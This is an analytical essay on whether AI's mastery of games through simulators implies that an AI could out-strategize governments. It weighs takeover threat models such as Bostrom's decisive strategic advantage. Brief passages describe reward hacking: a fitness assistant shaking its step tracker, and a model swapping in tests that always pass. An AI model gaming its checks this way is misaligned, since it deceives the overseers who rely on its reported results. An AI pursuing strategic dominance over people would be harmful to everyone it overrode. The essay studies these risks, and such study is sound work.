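# Human strategic success without simulators, and what it implies for AI

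## Why AI's victories in games may not carry over to war and politics

The simulator objection is an argument against treating AI's record in games as a preview of what a more general AI would do in war, politics and business. Some writers treat it that way because programs now play chess and Go far better than any person does. The objection is that these programs learned under conditions that generals and governments never have. They practised in a simulator, a program that reproduces the rules of a task exactly, so that an AI can try any move and see its result. The rules stayed fixed, and each game ended in an unambiguous score. The best-known reply is that humans came to dominate other species without any such help. The strength of that reply depends on what the objection claims, and people who make the objection often combine two different claims.

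In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using chess knowledge that its engineers had drawn from centuries of human play. Later programs needed less human knowledge. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from tens of thousands of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games and beat the older program by 100 games to 0. In December 2017, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

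### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of each game. The program combines a neural network with a search over future moves. For each position it is given, the network estimates the final result and assigns a probability to each possible move. The search starts from the current position and tries out a line of moves, preferring those that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet examined much. During training, it does this 800 times before choosing each move. The rules determine exactly what position each move leads to, whether the game is over and who has won. The moves that the search visits most often tend to be better than the network's first guesses, and each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability.

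All the training games were self-play, in which an AI improves by playing very many games against copies of itself. At the end of each game the program received a reward, the number that tells a learning system how well it did: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ so as to shrink the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those that the search arrived at, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes for a better search, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from. Play began at random and improved from there.

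AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate them. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero played in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and in a 100-game match the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

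The same method worked from one game to the next, but what the program learned in one game did not carry over to another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, and Silver and colleagues trained a new copy of the program for each game.

The search also depends on resetting the task, which means returning it to an earlier position to try a different move. In a game of 80 moves, counting both sides, AlphaZero does this 64,000 times.

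### The gap in ratings, and what some writers infer from it

Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023), in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, gives a rating of 3545 for Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. The gap is 706 points, and the standard formula gives Carlsen an expected score of

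1 / (1 + 10^(706/400)) ≈ 0.017

or fewer than two points in a hundred games. The exact figure deserves little trust. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, warns that such estimates are crude when the difference in skill is very large. That the engine would win nearly every decisive game is not in doubt.

People who have never faced a much stronger player tend to underestimate how much such a gap matters. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player believes that everyone in the "top tier" has learned the same core lessons and that only style and luck separate them. He loses to a visiting master who edits an essay between moves, but he never sees where he lost and thinks a late accident decided the game. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, an AI for one kind of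 task), Ted Sanders imagines AlphaZero playing all the world's grandmasters, who confer over a single move a day. He would bet his life savings on AlphaZero winning 100 games before they won one.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people had once expected great chess to require general powers of abstraction and planning, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He speculated that other abilities might yield to a similarly simple algorithm. If strategy in world politics is one of them, AI progress need not stop at human level, an AI may pass that level quickly, and adding more people to the other side would not help much. An actor with that ability might hold what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others combined.

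Apart from the question of simulators, one gap in the inference from games to war and politics is that chess gives both sides the same pieces. By the estimate Sanders uses, a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so removing AlphaZero's queen should lower its rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and an ordinary grandmaster rated 2500 would then beat it reliably. A new AI project would start at a much greater disadvantage than a missing queen against the world's armies and treasuries. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a team with a billion-dollar budget and argues that even if it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is plausible mainly if capabilities jump fast and take everyone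 else by surprise.

### What a game provides and a war does not

AI has won games in which players hide information, so the simulator objection is too weak to defend when it rests on the fact that chess and Go show everything on the board whereas real opponents hide things. Hidden information makes a game harder, but in January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional poker players over 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead. When Quanta Magazine reported this, the war game StarCraft II, where players see only the ground near their own units, was still out of reach. DeepMind's AlphaStar has since come to outplay almost all humans at it.

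Another version of the argument, that a planning program needs someone to write down the rules for it, is weak because MuZero learned its own model. Earlier planning programs relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, which kept them out of robotics and industrial control. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to remove that need, as they describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its model predicts only what matters for choosing a move: the reward, the likely best action and the expected result. By searching inside this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. In Go, the model still worked when the program searched for ten seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), MuZero does not need the real game while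 it is searching, only when it makes its move.

But MuZero still had to learn by playing in simulators. For its best results on Atari video games, it used 20 billion frames of play, more than ten years' worth at normal speed, with the points on the screen as reward. Its planning was also less useful in Atari than in Go. Extra search improved its Atari scores only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations a move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. This fits the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's warning to Quanta Magazine that a true model of an environment and a learned estimate of one are very different when the reality is complex.

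The objection is therefore stronger if it rests on practice rather than on the need for written rules or the problem of hidden cards. The game programs had practice that was easy to run, faithful to the real task, repeatable from any point, and scored without dispute. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Even a robot arm doesn't work in such a setting. A simulation can teach it basic physics but can't reproduce the details of touching a surface, so learning to screw on a bottle cap takes experience with real bottles. Nobody has a program that reproduces how an alliance holds together under pressure or how a parliament responds to a lost battle.

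It is also hard to define a score for an AI to maximize outside games. Even a self-driving car needs an objective that weighs speed, law and human life, and a careless choice can go badly wrong. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose objective was to engage people on Twitter, achieved this with racist insults, and the company withdrew it in less than a day. Success in war is hard to score even afterwards. A government may take the territory it wanted but ruin itself doing so, and historians may still disagree a century later about whether it won.

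### A learning signal that shrinks with the horizon

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, turned these differences into numbered claims. The two computer scientists expected AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, but they disputed the idea that an AI would take control by out-planning humanity.

Claim 4 of the essay concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Suppose a system must take H steps before it receives any reward, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that reach a meaningful result is then (1 − q)^H, which falls exponentially as H grows. The essay gives no figures, but if q were 5%, 36% of attempts would get through 20 steps and about 0.0035%, or one in 28,500, would get through 200.

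A simulator helps with this in two ways. First, it allows many attempts. With 44 million tries, as AlphaZero had at chess, around 1,500 would get through all 200 steps even at those odds. Second, it allows resets. If the learner can save its position every 20 steps and can tell when a stretch has failed, it needs on average 2.8 tries per stretch and about 28 to get through all ten, instead of 28,500 attempts from the beginning. Barak and Edelman cite the ability to reset, along with the small number of legal moves, as one reason for AlphaZero's success, and they note that life has no equivalent. A government that has mobilised its army, for example, cannot return to the moment before and try diplomacy instead.

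The arithmetic also leaves out the benefit of self-play. AlphaZero learned chess even though games are long and it was rewarded only at the end, so a long horizon alone doesn't prevent learning. When two beginners play each other, one of them sometimes wins, and the program can use those results to begin telling good positions from bad ones. Its opponent then improves at the same pace. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that in self-play, an AI's opponent immediately uses whatever the AI discovers against it, so the AI must keep improving. A newcomer to power politics faces established states from the start, rather than opponents that improve along with it, and may lose every time without learning much about why.

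The constant 5% risk of failure per step is probably too pessimistic for long tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant failure rate fitted AI agents' results on research-engineering tasks fairly well. But after reviewing a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the risk of failure falls the longer an agent has kept going. Hamilton fitted survival curves of the form exp(−(λt)^k), where k = 1 means a constant risk and a smaller k means a falling one. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. If survival at 20 steps stays at 36%, as in the example above, survival at 200 steps rises from 0.0035% to about 1.7% with the AI value of k and 9% with the human value.

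These measurements come from finished agents doing technical tasks, so applying them to how a strategist learns is a stretch. Ord also cautions that different curves fit the data about equally well but give very different predictions for very long and very short tasks. Yet the exact rate of decay matters a great deal to Claim 4, and nobody has measured it for anything like diplomacy. The claim is also about reward that comes only at the end. If a long task gives usable signs of progress along the way, as Atari games do with their points, the signal need not fade so fast. In politics, though, such signs can mislead, since a popular policy may be ruinous.

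### Returns to skill at long range

Claim 1, which is not about training, is that skill at processing information helps less and less as the time horizon lengthens. Barak and Edelman start with the example of weather. Over a few days, a sophisticated forecasting model is much more accurate than a simple one. Further out, the atmosphere is so unpredictable that the sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect large human affairs to behave the same way because so many hard-to-predict agents take part. They cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to spend effort only on questions of middling difficulty, since effort is unnecessary on easy questions and doesn't help with impenetrable ones. They also take the moderate test scores of chief executives and politicians as a sign that raw cognitive skill counts for less in such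 jobs.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. The all-AI firm gains a real edge only if its leader can find strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which look bad at every intermediate step and pay off through a tree of moves and countermoves too large to explain to a human. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies exist in a world as noisy as ours. They consider their claims more likely true than false, but not proven.

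The weather comparison is arguably less decisive than it looks, because chess engines also have a limited horizon. A modern engine looks ahead some dozens of moves, often well short of the end of the game. It wins anyway by repeatedly reaching slightly better positions and letting the advantages add up. A strategist who could see six weeks ahead where rivals saw four might do the same without any ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman reply, in the most important part of their essay, that humans will have short-term AI as well. If the edge comes from many good short-range decisions, a human-led firm can buy it too. They think a system that also does its own long-range planning would have little further advantage.

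In the comments on Sanders's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued the opposite, that a weaker mind fares worse the more complicated and poorly understood the domain is. Even the cleverest player can't beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, because the game has so little to discover. Chess has more, and the real world has vastly more. In his example, present-day Russia could easily overrun the Earth of the 11th century. Another commenter replied that this example depends on Russia's factories and tanks, and that the outcome would be much less obvious if 200 people went back with only their modern knowledge. The returns to intelligence might equally run out sooner in a complicated world. Neither side measured how the advantage of intelligence changes with complexity, and it can't be worked out from chess ratings.

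### Trial and error, and knowledge that others hold

Lee reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As a student he helped write a chess program that listed every sequence of four moves, scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards to the best choice. It played well enough to beat his professor. The method worked because a program can compute what a chess move does, whereas in most of life people have to try something to learn its effects. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament, start-up founders release rough products to learn whether anyone wants them, and armies discover in the first days of fighting which of their assumptions were wrong. Such experiments are slow and usually need the help of other people, who will want to know what they are helping with.

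Lee raised this with Bostrom in an interview. Bostrom granted the difficulty but thought a cleverer designer could avoid much of the testing by choosing designs that tolerate uncertainty, as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. That is a fair point about engineering. An equivalent in coalition politics is harder to identify, though a cautious strategist can prefer plans that still work if a few guesses are wrong.

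Lee's other argument is that knowledge is spread among many people and organizations. He borrows the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the facts they needed were scattered among millions of people. Computing power can be moved from one problem to another, but knowing French literature does not help anyone design a rocket. Much of what rocket firms know about rockets and armies know about weapons is not in any public data set, and they have no reason to give it to a rival. Lee therefore expects many strong AIs, controlled by many different parties, and none that takes over.

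One reader replied under the essay that Lee was wrong to draw a sharp line between chess and the real world. The reader argued that chess is far too large to search exhaustively, so engines rely on rough judgments of what a position is worth, which people once learned by trial and error and AlphaZero learned for itself. On this view, the real world is just larger and harder to experiment in. The reply is right about how engines work, but Lee was writing about the difficulty of experimenting, which AlphaZero did not face because it could run 44 million experiments.

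### The training claim and the ceiling claim

These arguments support two different conclusions, and people who raise the simulator objection often shift from one to the other. The training claim is that today's methods cannot produce a superhuman strategist without a simulator to practise in. The ceiling claim is that no intelligence, however it was developed, could gain much from better strategy, because the world is too unpredictable.

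Current methods may be unable to train excellent strategists, or excellent strategy may bring little advantage in war and politics, and either could be true without the other. Perhaps a brilliant enough strategist could outmaneuver every government on Earth, but current methods have no way to train one. Safety would then depend on a technical obstacle that a new method might remove. Or perhaps developers will find a way to train excellent strategists next year, and these will do hardly better than a competent minister with good staff. In that case safety would depend on how little strategic skill can achieve in the world, and would outlast any advance in AI.

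Claim 4 and most of what Finn and Bengio said about simulation fall under the training claim, while Claim 1 is a ceiling claim. Barak and Edelman separate the two better than many who repeat their arguments. They grant for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that plans over years, and use Claim 4 only to argue that developers will also train powerful systems on short-term objectives. Lee's essay mixes the two claims. Slow trial and error limits how any mind learns, however it was trained, but a mind that learned more from each experiment would still pull ahead. Scattered knowledge limits what a single actor can do, but we can infer little from that about how much a well-informed actor could gain from thinking better.

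The training claim would be wrong if an AI became a superior strategist without a simulator of the task. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) offers a first hint of this. It set language models (AIs trained first to predict text) against experienced human evaluators in a tournament of predictions about new business ventures. Both sides had the same information, the outcomes were not yet known, and the best models did substantially better than the humans. The study compares this result with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, but notes that it tested only one kind of prediction and that strategy has no single champion whose defeat would show that AI had surpassed humans. Predicting which venture will succeed also demands much less than running one against rivals who fight back.

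The ceiling claim is harder to test than the training claim because it concerns strategists better than any who have lived. Humans became formidable strategists without a simulator, which counts against the training claim unless evolution and history were themselves a kind of practice. But human history can't directly show how much further a better mind could go.

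## The reply that humans won without simulators

Humans came to dominate every other large animal, and some human groups came to dominate their rivals, though no hunter, general or prime minister has ever practised in an exact simulator. The human counterexample is the argument that simulators, fixed rules and clear rewards therefore cannot be necessary for strategic success, and that AlphaZero needed them only because of how DeepMind trained it. The full argument below is a reconstruction. Kaj Sotala and Steven Byrnes come closest to it, but each defends only part of it.

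1. Humans gained dominance over other species, and some human groups gained it over others.
2. They did so largely through better strategy.
3. They had no simulator to practise in, no fixed rules and no agreed score.
4. So strategic success does not require those aids.
5. Human strategic ability comes from a physical learning system, the brain, and engineers could in principle build a machine that learns as well under the same conditions.
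6. So an AI could become a superior strategist without those aids.

### How much the argument proves

If the premises are true, the argument shows that strategic success is possible without a simulator, because a single exception refutes the rule that every successful strategist needs one. But few people who raise the simulator objection hold that rule. The training claim concerns only today's AI methods. Napoleon wasn't trained by those methods, so an AI trained by them may still need a simulator even if he didn't.

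The human case removes one reason for believing the training claim, the idea that nobody can learn war and politics without exact practice. Anyone who still holds the claim has to point to something that brains have and current AI systems lack.

The historical evidence also stops at human level. People beat mammoths, wolves and one another, whereas AlphaZero was remarkable because it beat the best people. To conclude from this history that an AI could outplay governments, we must also assume that the ability which separates humans from other animals continues to give an advantage well above the human level. That assumption directly contradicts the ceiling claim.

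Humans also may not have won through strategy. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's case against the view that humans succeeded through raw intelligence. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country usually starved, even though food was plentiful. If Henrich is right, much of the success that the argument credits to strategy came from inherited know-how. The premise that humans had no practice is also open to dispute, since evolution and recorded history may have been a kind of training run.

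### What people use in place of a simulator

A simulator gives a learner a huge number of attempts, each using few resources. People get few attempts, so they have to learn more from each one. Abstraction, analogy and language help them do that.

Abstraction means ignoring most of the detail. If crises can differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, there are about a billion possible crises (2³⁰), and no one will meet the same one twice. A strategist who judges that only five of those respects matter has 32 kinds of crisis to learn about. Analogy matches cases by their structure, such as who threatened whom and who had room to back down, so a lesson from one case can apply to another with different countries and weapons. Language lets people learn from what others tried, including attempts that killed the people who made them.

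President John F. Kennedy relied on all of these in October 1962, when he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. No leader had faced that situation before. His advisers reduced a mass of intelligence to a few questions, chiefly whether a move would kill Soviet soldiers and whether it would leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a way to retreat. An air strike would kill soldiers and could not be undone, while a naval blockade let Khrushchev decide how to respond and could be tightened later.

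The president's brother Robert Kennedy and the under secretary of state, George Ball, also compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The president had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how governments slid into war in 1914, three years before he was born. He chose the blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

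The outcome doesn't show how good the decision was. Kennedy went through the crisis only once, whereas AlphaZero could have replayed it from the first day thousands of times. His advisers' simplified picture also lacked an important fact, because they did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

Analogy can also mislead. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the 1965 decisions that took the United States into a ground war in Vietnam. He found that the officials who favoured intervention were influenced most by the comparison with Korea, where American troops had saved the south after the communist north invaded in 1950. The comparison suggested that intervention would work, but also that it could provoke China, which had entered the Korean War when American troops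 advanced towards its border. Khong argues that this risk helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over harsher options.

But the war in Vietnam was in large part an insurgency inside the south, against a weak government and without a front line. Ball pointed out these differences at the time. His colleagues kept the analogy, and the results that might have led them to correct it took years to arrive, whereas a player in a simulator would have had them the same afternoon.

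### Sotala on the limits of prediction

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016; published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017) starts from the psychology of expertise rather than from human conquest. It disputes the argument that extra intelligence helps little with long-range prediction, which Barak and Edelman later made using the example of weather. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but he sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

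One of Sotala's reasons is that the width of the birth canal and the brain's high energy use limit how large the brain can be. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at just the level these constraints allow. Sotala also cites a 50-year study of exceptionally talented young people. Within the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% did. However, patents are a poor proxy for political success, and Barak and Edelman could point to politicians' moderate test scores in reply.

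Sotala's evidence from forecasting is more relevant. In a tournament on world events, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. So skill can extend how far ahead people predict, at least within the human range. Sotala expects that an AI could adapt to events faster than its opponents, as a strong player wins without having worked out the whole game from the first move. He does not conclude that it could write a complete plan for conquest in advance.

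Sotala also addresses the lack of a simulator. An AI can simulate chess and Go perfectly, but it can simulate people only as well as it currently understands them, so it needs outside data to find its mistakes. He suggests that recordings could supply this data. Chess players spend more time studying published games, guessing the master's next move and checking it, than playing live opponents. An AI could study forums, e-mail lists and videos of people interacting in the same way.

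Learning from an archive would teach a learner more about predicting decisions than about making them. A learner can read the transcripts of Kennedy's meetings, guess what he will decide and check the guess. It can't check what Khrushchev would have done after an air strike, because there was no air strike. It could test that in a simulator, but with only an archive it would have to find a similar case in which someone chose differently and reason by analogy.

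Sotala became more cautious when he revised the manuscript. He had ended the preprint by calling takeovers within days or weeks plausible, but he left this out of the revised abstract. In a footnote, he grants that fields with objective criteria for good performance were "basically the only ones" that the AI methods of the time could truly master, which is close to the training claim.

### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

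Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends drawing conclusions about AI from human brains. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm across its whole surface, starting from random settings. The instructions for building the brain must fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet brains of this design invented farming, science and billion-dollar companies. Byrnes infers that there is a powerful, fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found.

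He contrasts this with the way developers extend AI to a new job. To have an AI run a restaurant, they might collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for it to practise in. Human restaurant owners don't learn that way. Likewise, a person handed the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without needing an engineering project first.

Byrnes thinks the brain manages this through reinforcement learning and model-based planning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. He expects that language models will never fully match this ability, but that a different kind of AI will. Because of the human example, he rejects the broad claim that learning needs a simulator, but he remains doubtful about current methods. He hopes that research on the other kind of AI fails until someone knows how to make the result safe.

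Neuroscientists disagree about how the cortex learns, and some of Byrnes's readers doubt that something as intricate as the brain has a simple algorithm at its core. His examples may also overstate how far human inventions departed from what people already did. He lists farming among the inventions that had no straightforward connection to life on the savannah, but foragers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants, as James C. Scott describes in *Against the Grain*. Farming could have grown out of those practices in small steps.

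### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

If brains can learn without simulators, the game programs' dependence on them must come from something about those programs. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, largely agree. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they divide recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", programs mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but not open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models became far more general by learning from human text, but they lacked the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero had discovered new strategies in chess.

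Silver and Sutton want to combine the two by having AI systems learn from acting in the world. Such a system would keep learning over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would build a model of how the world responds to its actions, and correct the model when its predictions were wrong. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure the results of its actions. At present a human expert often scores an AI's advice before anyone has followed it, so the AI isn't rewarded for a good strategy if the expert fails to appreciate it. A grounded reward for health advice might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

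To show why this contact with reality matters, they imagine training an AI on past human reasoning. An AI trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have explained them in Newton's terms. By the same logic, a model trained on the military writing of 1913 would probably have recommended frontal attacks.

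Their best example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker provides the exact rules, unlimited resets and indisputable verdicts that made AlphaZero's training easy. So although AlphaProof shows how much a system can gain by going beyond human examples, it still learned with a simulator.

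A system can also raise a grounded reward without doing what its designers wanted. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn from experience, but he rejects their plan for controlling it. He notes that a fitness assistant rewarded for the steps on a user's tracker could raise its score by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. A measure of political success, such as territory or approval ratings, would be open to similar tricks.

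### How language models are trained

Language models come closer than AlphaProof to a real exception, because the first stage of their training, called pretraining, uses no simulator at all. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, x₂, … and tries to predict each one from those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

L = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

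which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. There is no opponent and nobody wins or loses. This resembles Sotala's proposal to learn from records, and the records include memoirs, histories and treaties. It gives the model some of the benefit that people get from language.

Pretraining also gives the model other people's habits. Byrnes points out that it turns observation directly into behaviour, because the model sees which letter came next and learns to produce it, whereas people copy others only when they want to. To get past imitation, developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning. In one form, which Silver and Sutton criticise, people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Another uses tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass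 a set of tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this second form for its R1 model of January 2025. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

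If two attempts out of eight are right, each correct one gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every A is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

That is why pretraining matters so much to the second stage. Suppose a system with no knowledge would succeed once in 28,500 attempts, as in the earlier 200-step example. A group of 64 attempts would then contain a success only about 0.2% of the time. If pretraining on human text has already raised the success rate to 5%, a group would contain a success 96% of the time. A language model therefore gets its first useful signals by starting from what people know, whereas AlphaZero got them by playing against itself when both sides were still weak.

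### How far the simulator comes back

In mathematics and programming, the second stage restores most of what AlphaZero had. The reward is a clear number, and the model can retry the same problem as often as the developer likes. Practice can be more realistic than in robotics, because code that runs on an isolated test computer is real code. The checks are still imperfect. Byrnes notes that a model rewarded for passing tests might replace them with ones that always pass.

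For office work, developers can build artificial environments by copying websites and programs and writing a script that checks whether the task was done. The usefulness of these environments depends on how closely they match the originals. Byrnes believes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on such environments and on specialised data.

Nothing equivalent exists for war or high politics. Developers could pay experts to grade war plans, but the model would then be rewarded for matching the experts' beliefs, and a plan that was better than they could recognise would score badly. A wargame with a computer umpire would give a clear result, but only about which plans work under the umpire's rules. So the stage of training best suited to taking a model past its human teachers works most easily in fields where someone can check the answer. What a model learns in those fields may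 still carry over to others. The tournament on new business ventures, in which language models made better predictions than experienced people, is a reason not to rule that out.

### Attempts to learn from the world itself

*Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue these ideas. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes AI systems that learn purely from an environment through reinforcement learning, with no pretraining or human data. An investor's announcement is weak evidence that this will work. The plan also resembles human learning less than a language model does, since people learn a great deal from one another. How it bears on the simulator objection depends on the environment. The company is extending AlphaZero's method if it uses a simulator, whereas systems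 that learn in the real world will gain experience slowly.

AI systems could speed it up by running many copies at once. If a million copies of a model each worked for a week and pooled what they learned, they would gather about 19,000 years of experience. Turning this experience into knowledge is difficult. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output gains nothing, because it is already the best possible predictor of that output. Byrnes expects that even a model trained only on its considered conclusions would gradually lock in its mistakes. Critics reply that developers could keep only the results that experiments or other outside data had confirmed.

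A model that negotiates with suppliers gets plenty of outside confirmation, since every deal closes at some price, but such confirmation is scarce for wars. The Correlates of War project, which catalogues armed conflicts, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, compared with AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. Running a million copies of a model would not make wars more frequent. The copies would have to apply what they had learned from small disputes to large ones, and they could draw the wrong analogy, as Johnson's advisers did when they compared Vietnam to Korea.

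## The rejoinder that human strategists perform poorly

The officials who took the United States into Vietnam were experienced, well informed and, by most accounts, very clever. Failures like theirs suggest a different answer to the human counterexample, which is that people have made strategy without simulators but may never have been very good at it. People also played chess for centuries without simulators, and the best of them would now lose to a program on a phone. If generals and ministers fall as far short of what is possible as human chess players did, their history shows only that a learner can reach a low standard without exact practice.

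The rejoinder concerns contests among humans. It has little bearing on human dominance over other species, since people who are mediocre strategists against other people may still outwit animals such as mammoths.

### Betts's doubts about strategy, and his defence of it

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, sets out ten critiques of the idea that anyone can carry out a strategy, and answers each. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends".

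According to one critique, nobody can reliably tell a reasonable risk from a foolish one in advance, and observers afterwards mistake the winner's luck for genius. Winston Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in 1940 now looks inspired, but the historian David Reynolds called it the right policy for the wrong reasons, because the British government believed that Germany's economy was close to its limits and that the United States would soon enter the war. Betts answers that a strategy is a bet, which we can judge by the odds and stakes as they looked at the time. That is sound in principle, but nobody can rerun 1940 to find out what the odds were.

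A related critique is that war is too complicated for plans to control. Tolstoy gave a version of it in *War and Peace*, where commanders' orders hardly affect the battle. Betts replies that disorder is a matter of degree. Some operations do go much as planned. In June 1967, Israeli pilots followed a plan they had rehearsed for years and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours.

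Other critiques concern psychology. Leaders may go to war to satisfy personal needs that they don't recognise, and even a leader with clear motives can't think through every link between means and ends. Betts points out that a personal motive doesn't make the strategic reason false. A president who wants to look tough may also have a workable plan. Mental limits affect all other difficult decisions too, and people still make some of those decisions well.

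Betts also discusses friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the many small difficulties that make simple things hard in war. In late 1966, Polish diplomats were arranging secret talks between Washington and Hanoi. American commanders had permission to bomb targets near Hanoi, but bad weather had delayed them. The weather cleared while the diplomats were still at work, American aircraft bombed the targets, and Hanoi called off the talks. Betts uses friction mainly to argue against finely tuned plans. A simple plan with a wide margin for error can survive a good deal of it.

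Betts's last critique is that compromise, which politicians need to govern, can ruin a military plan. Clausewitz observed that a short jump is easier than a long one, but nobody crosses a wide ditch by jumping halfway first. Betts takes this danger seriously, but he treats it as a reason to avoid force when the stakes don't justify using enough of it, not as proof that strategy is impossible.

Betts defends strategy partly because the alternative is killing without a purpose. Yet he rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy as "weak at best", which concedes much of the rejoinder. His critiques based on luck and friction support the ceiling claim, because these would hamper any strategist. But self-deception and bad compromises, which he also cites, are human failings, and a strategist without them might do considerably better.

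### How often starting a war pays

States that start wars usually choose the time and the opponent, so they ought to win more often than they lose. Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has tested this with a list of 94 wars since 1648. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) counts a conflict if it killed at least 1,000 people in combat and involved at least one great or rising power. Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) reports that initiators won about half of their wars militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

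The military and political outcomes of a war can differ. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 and then faced an insurgency, and Lebow regards the war as a military victory and a political defeat. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel but later recovered the Sinai Peninsula through a peace treaty.

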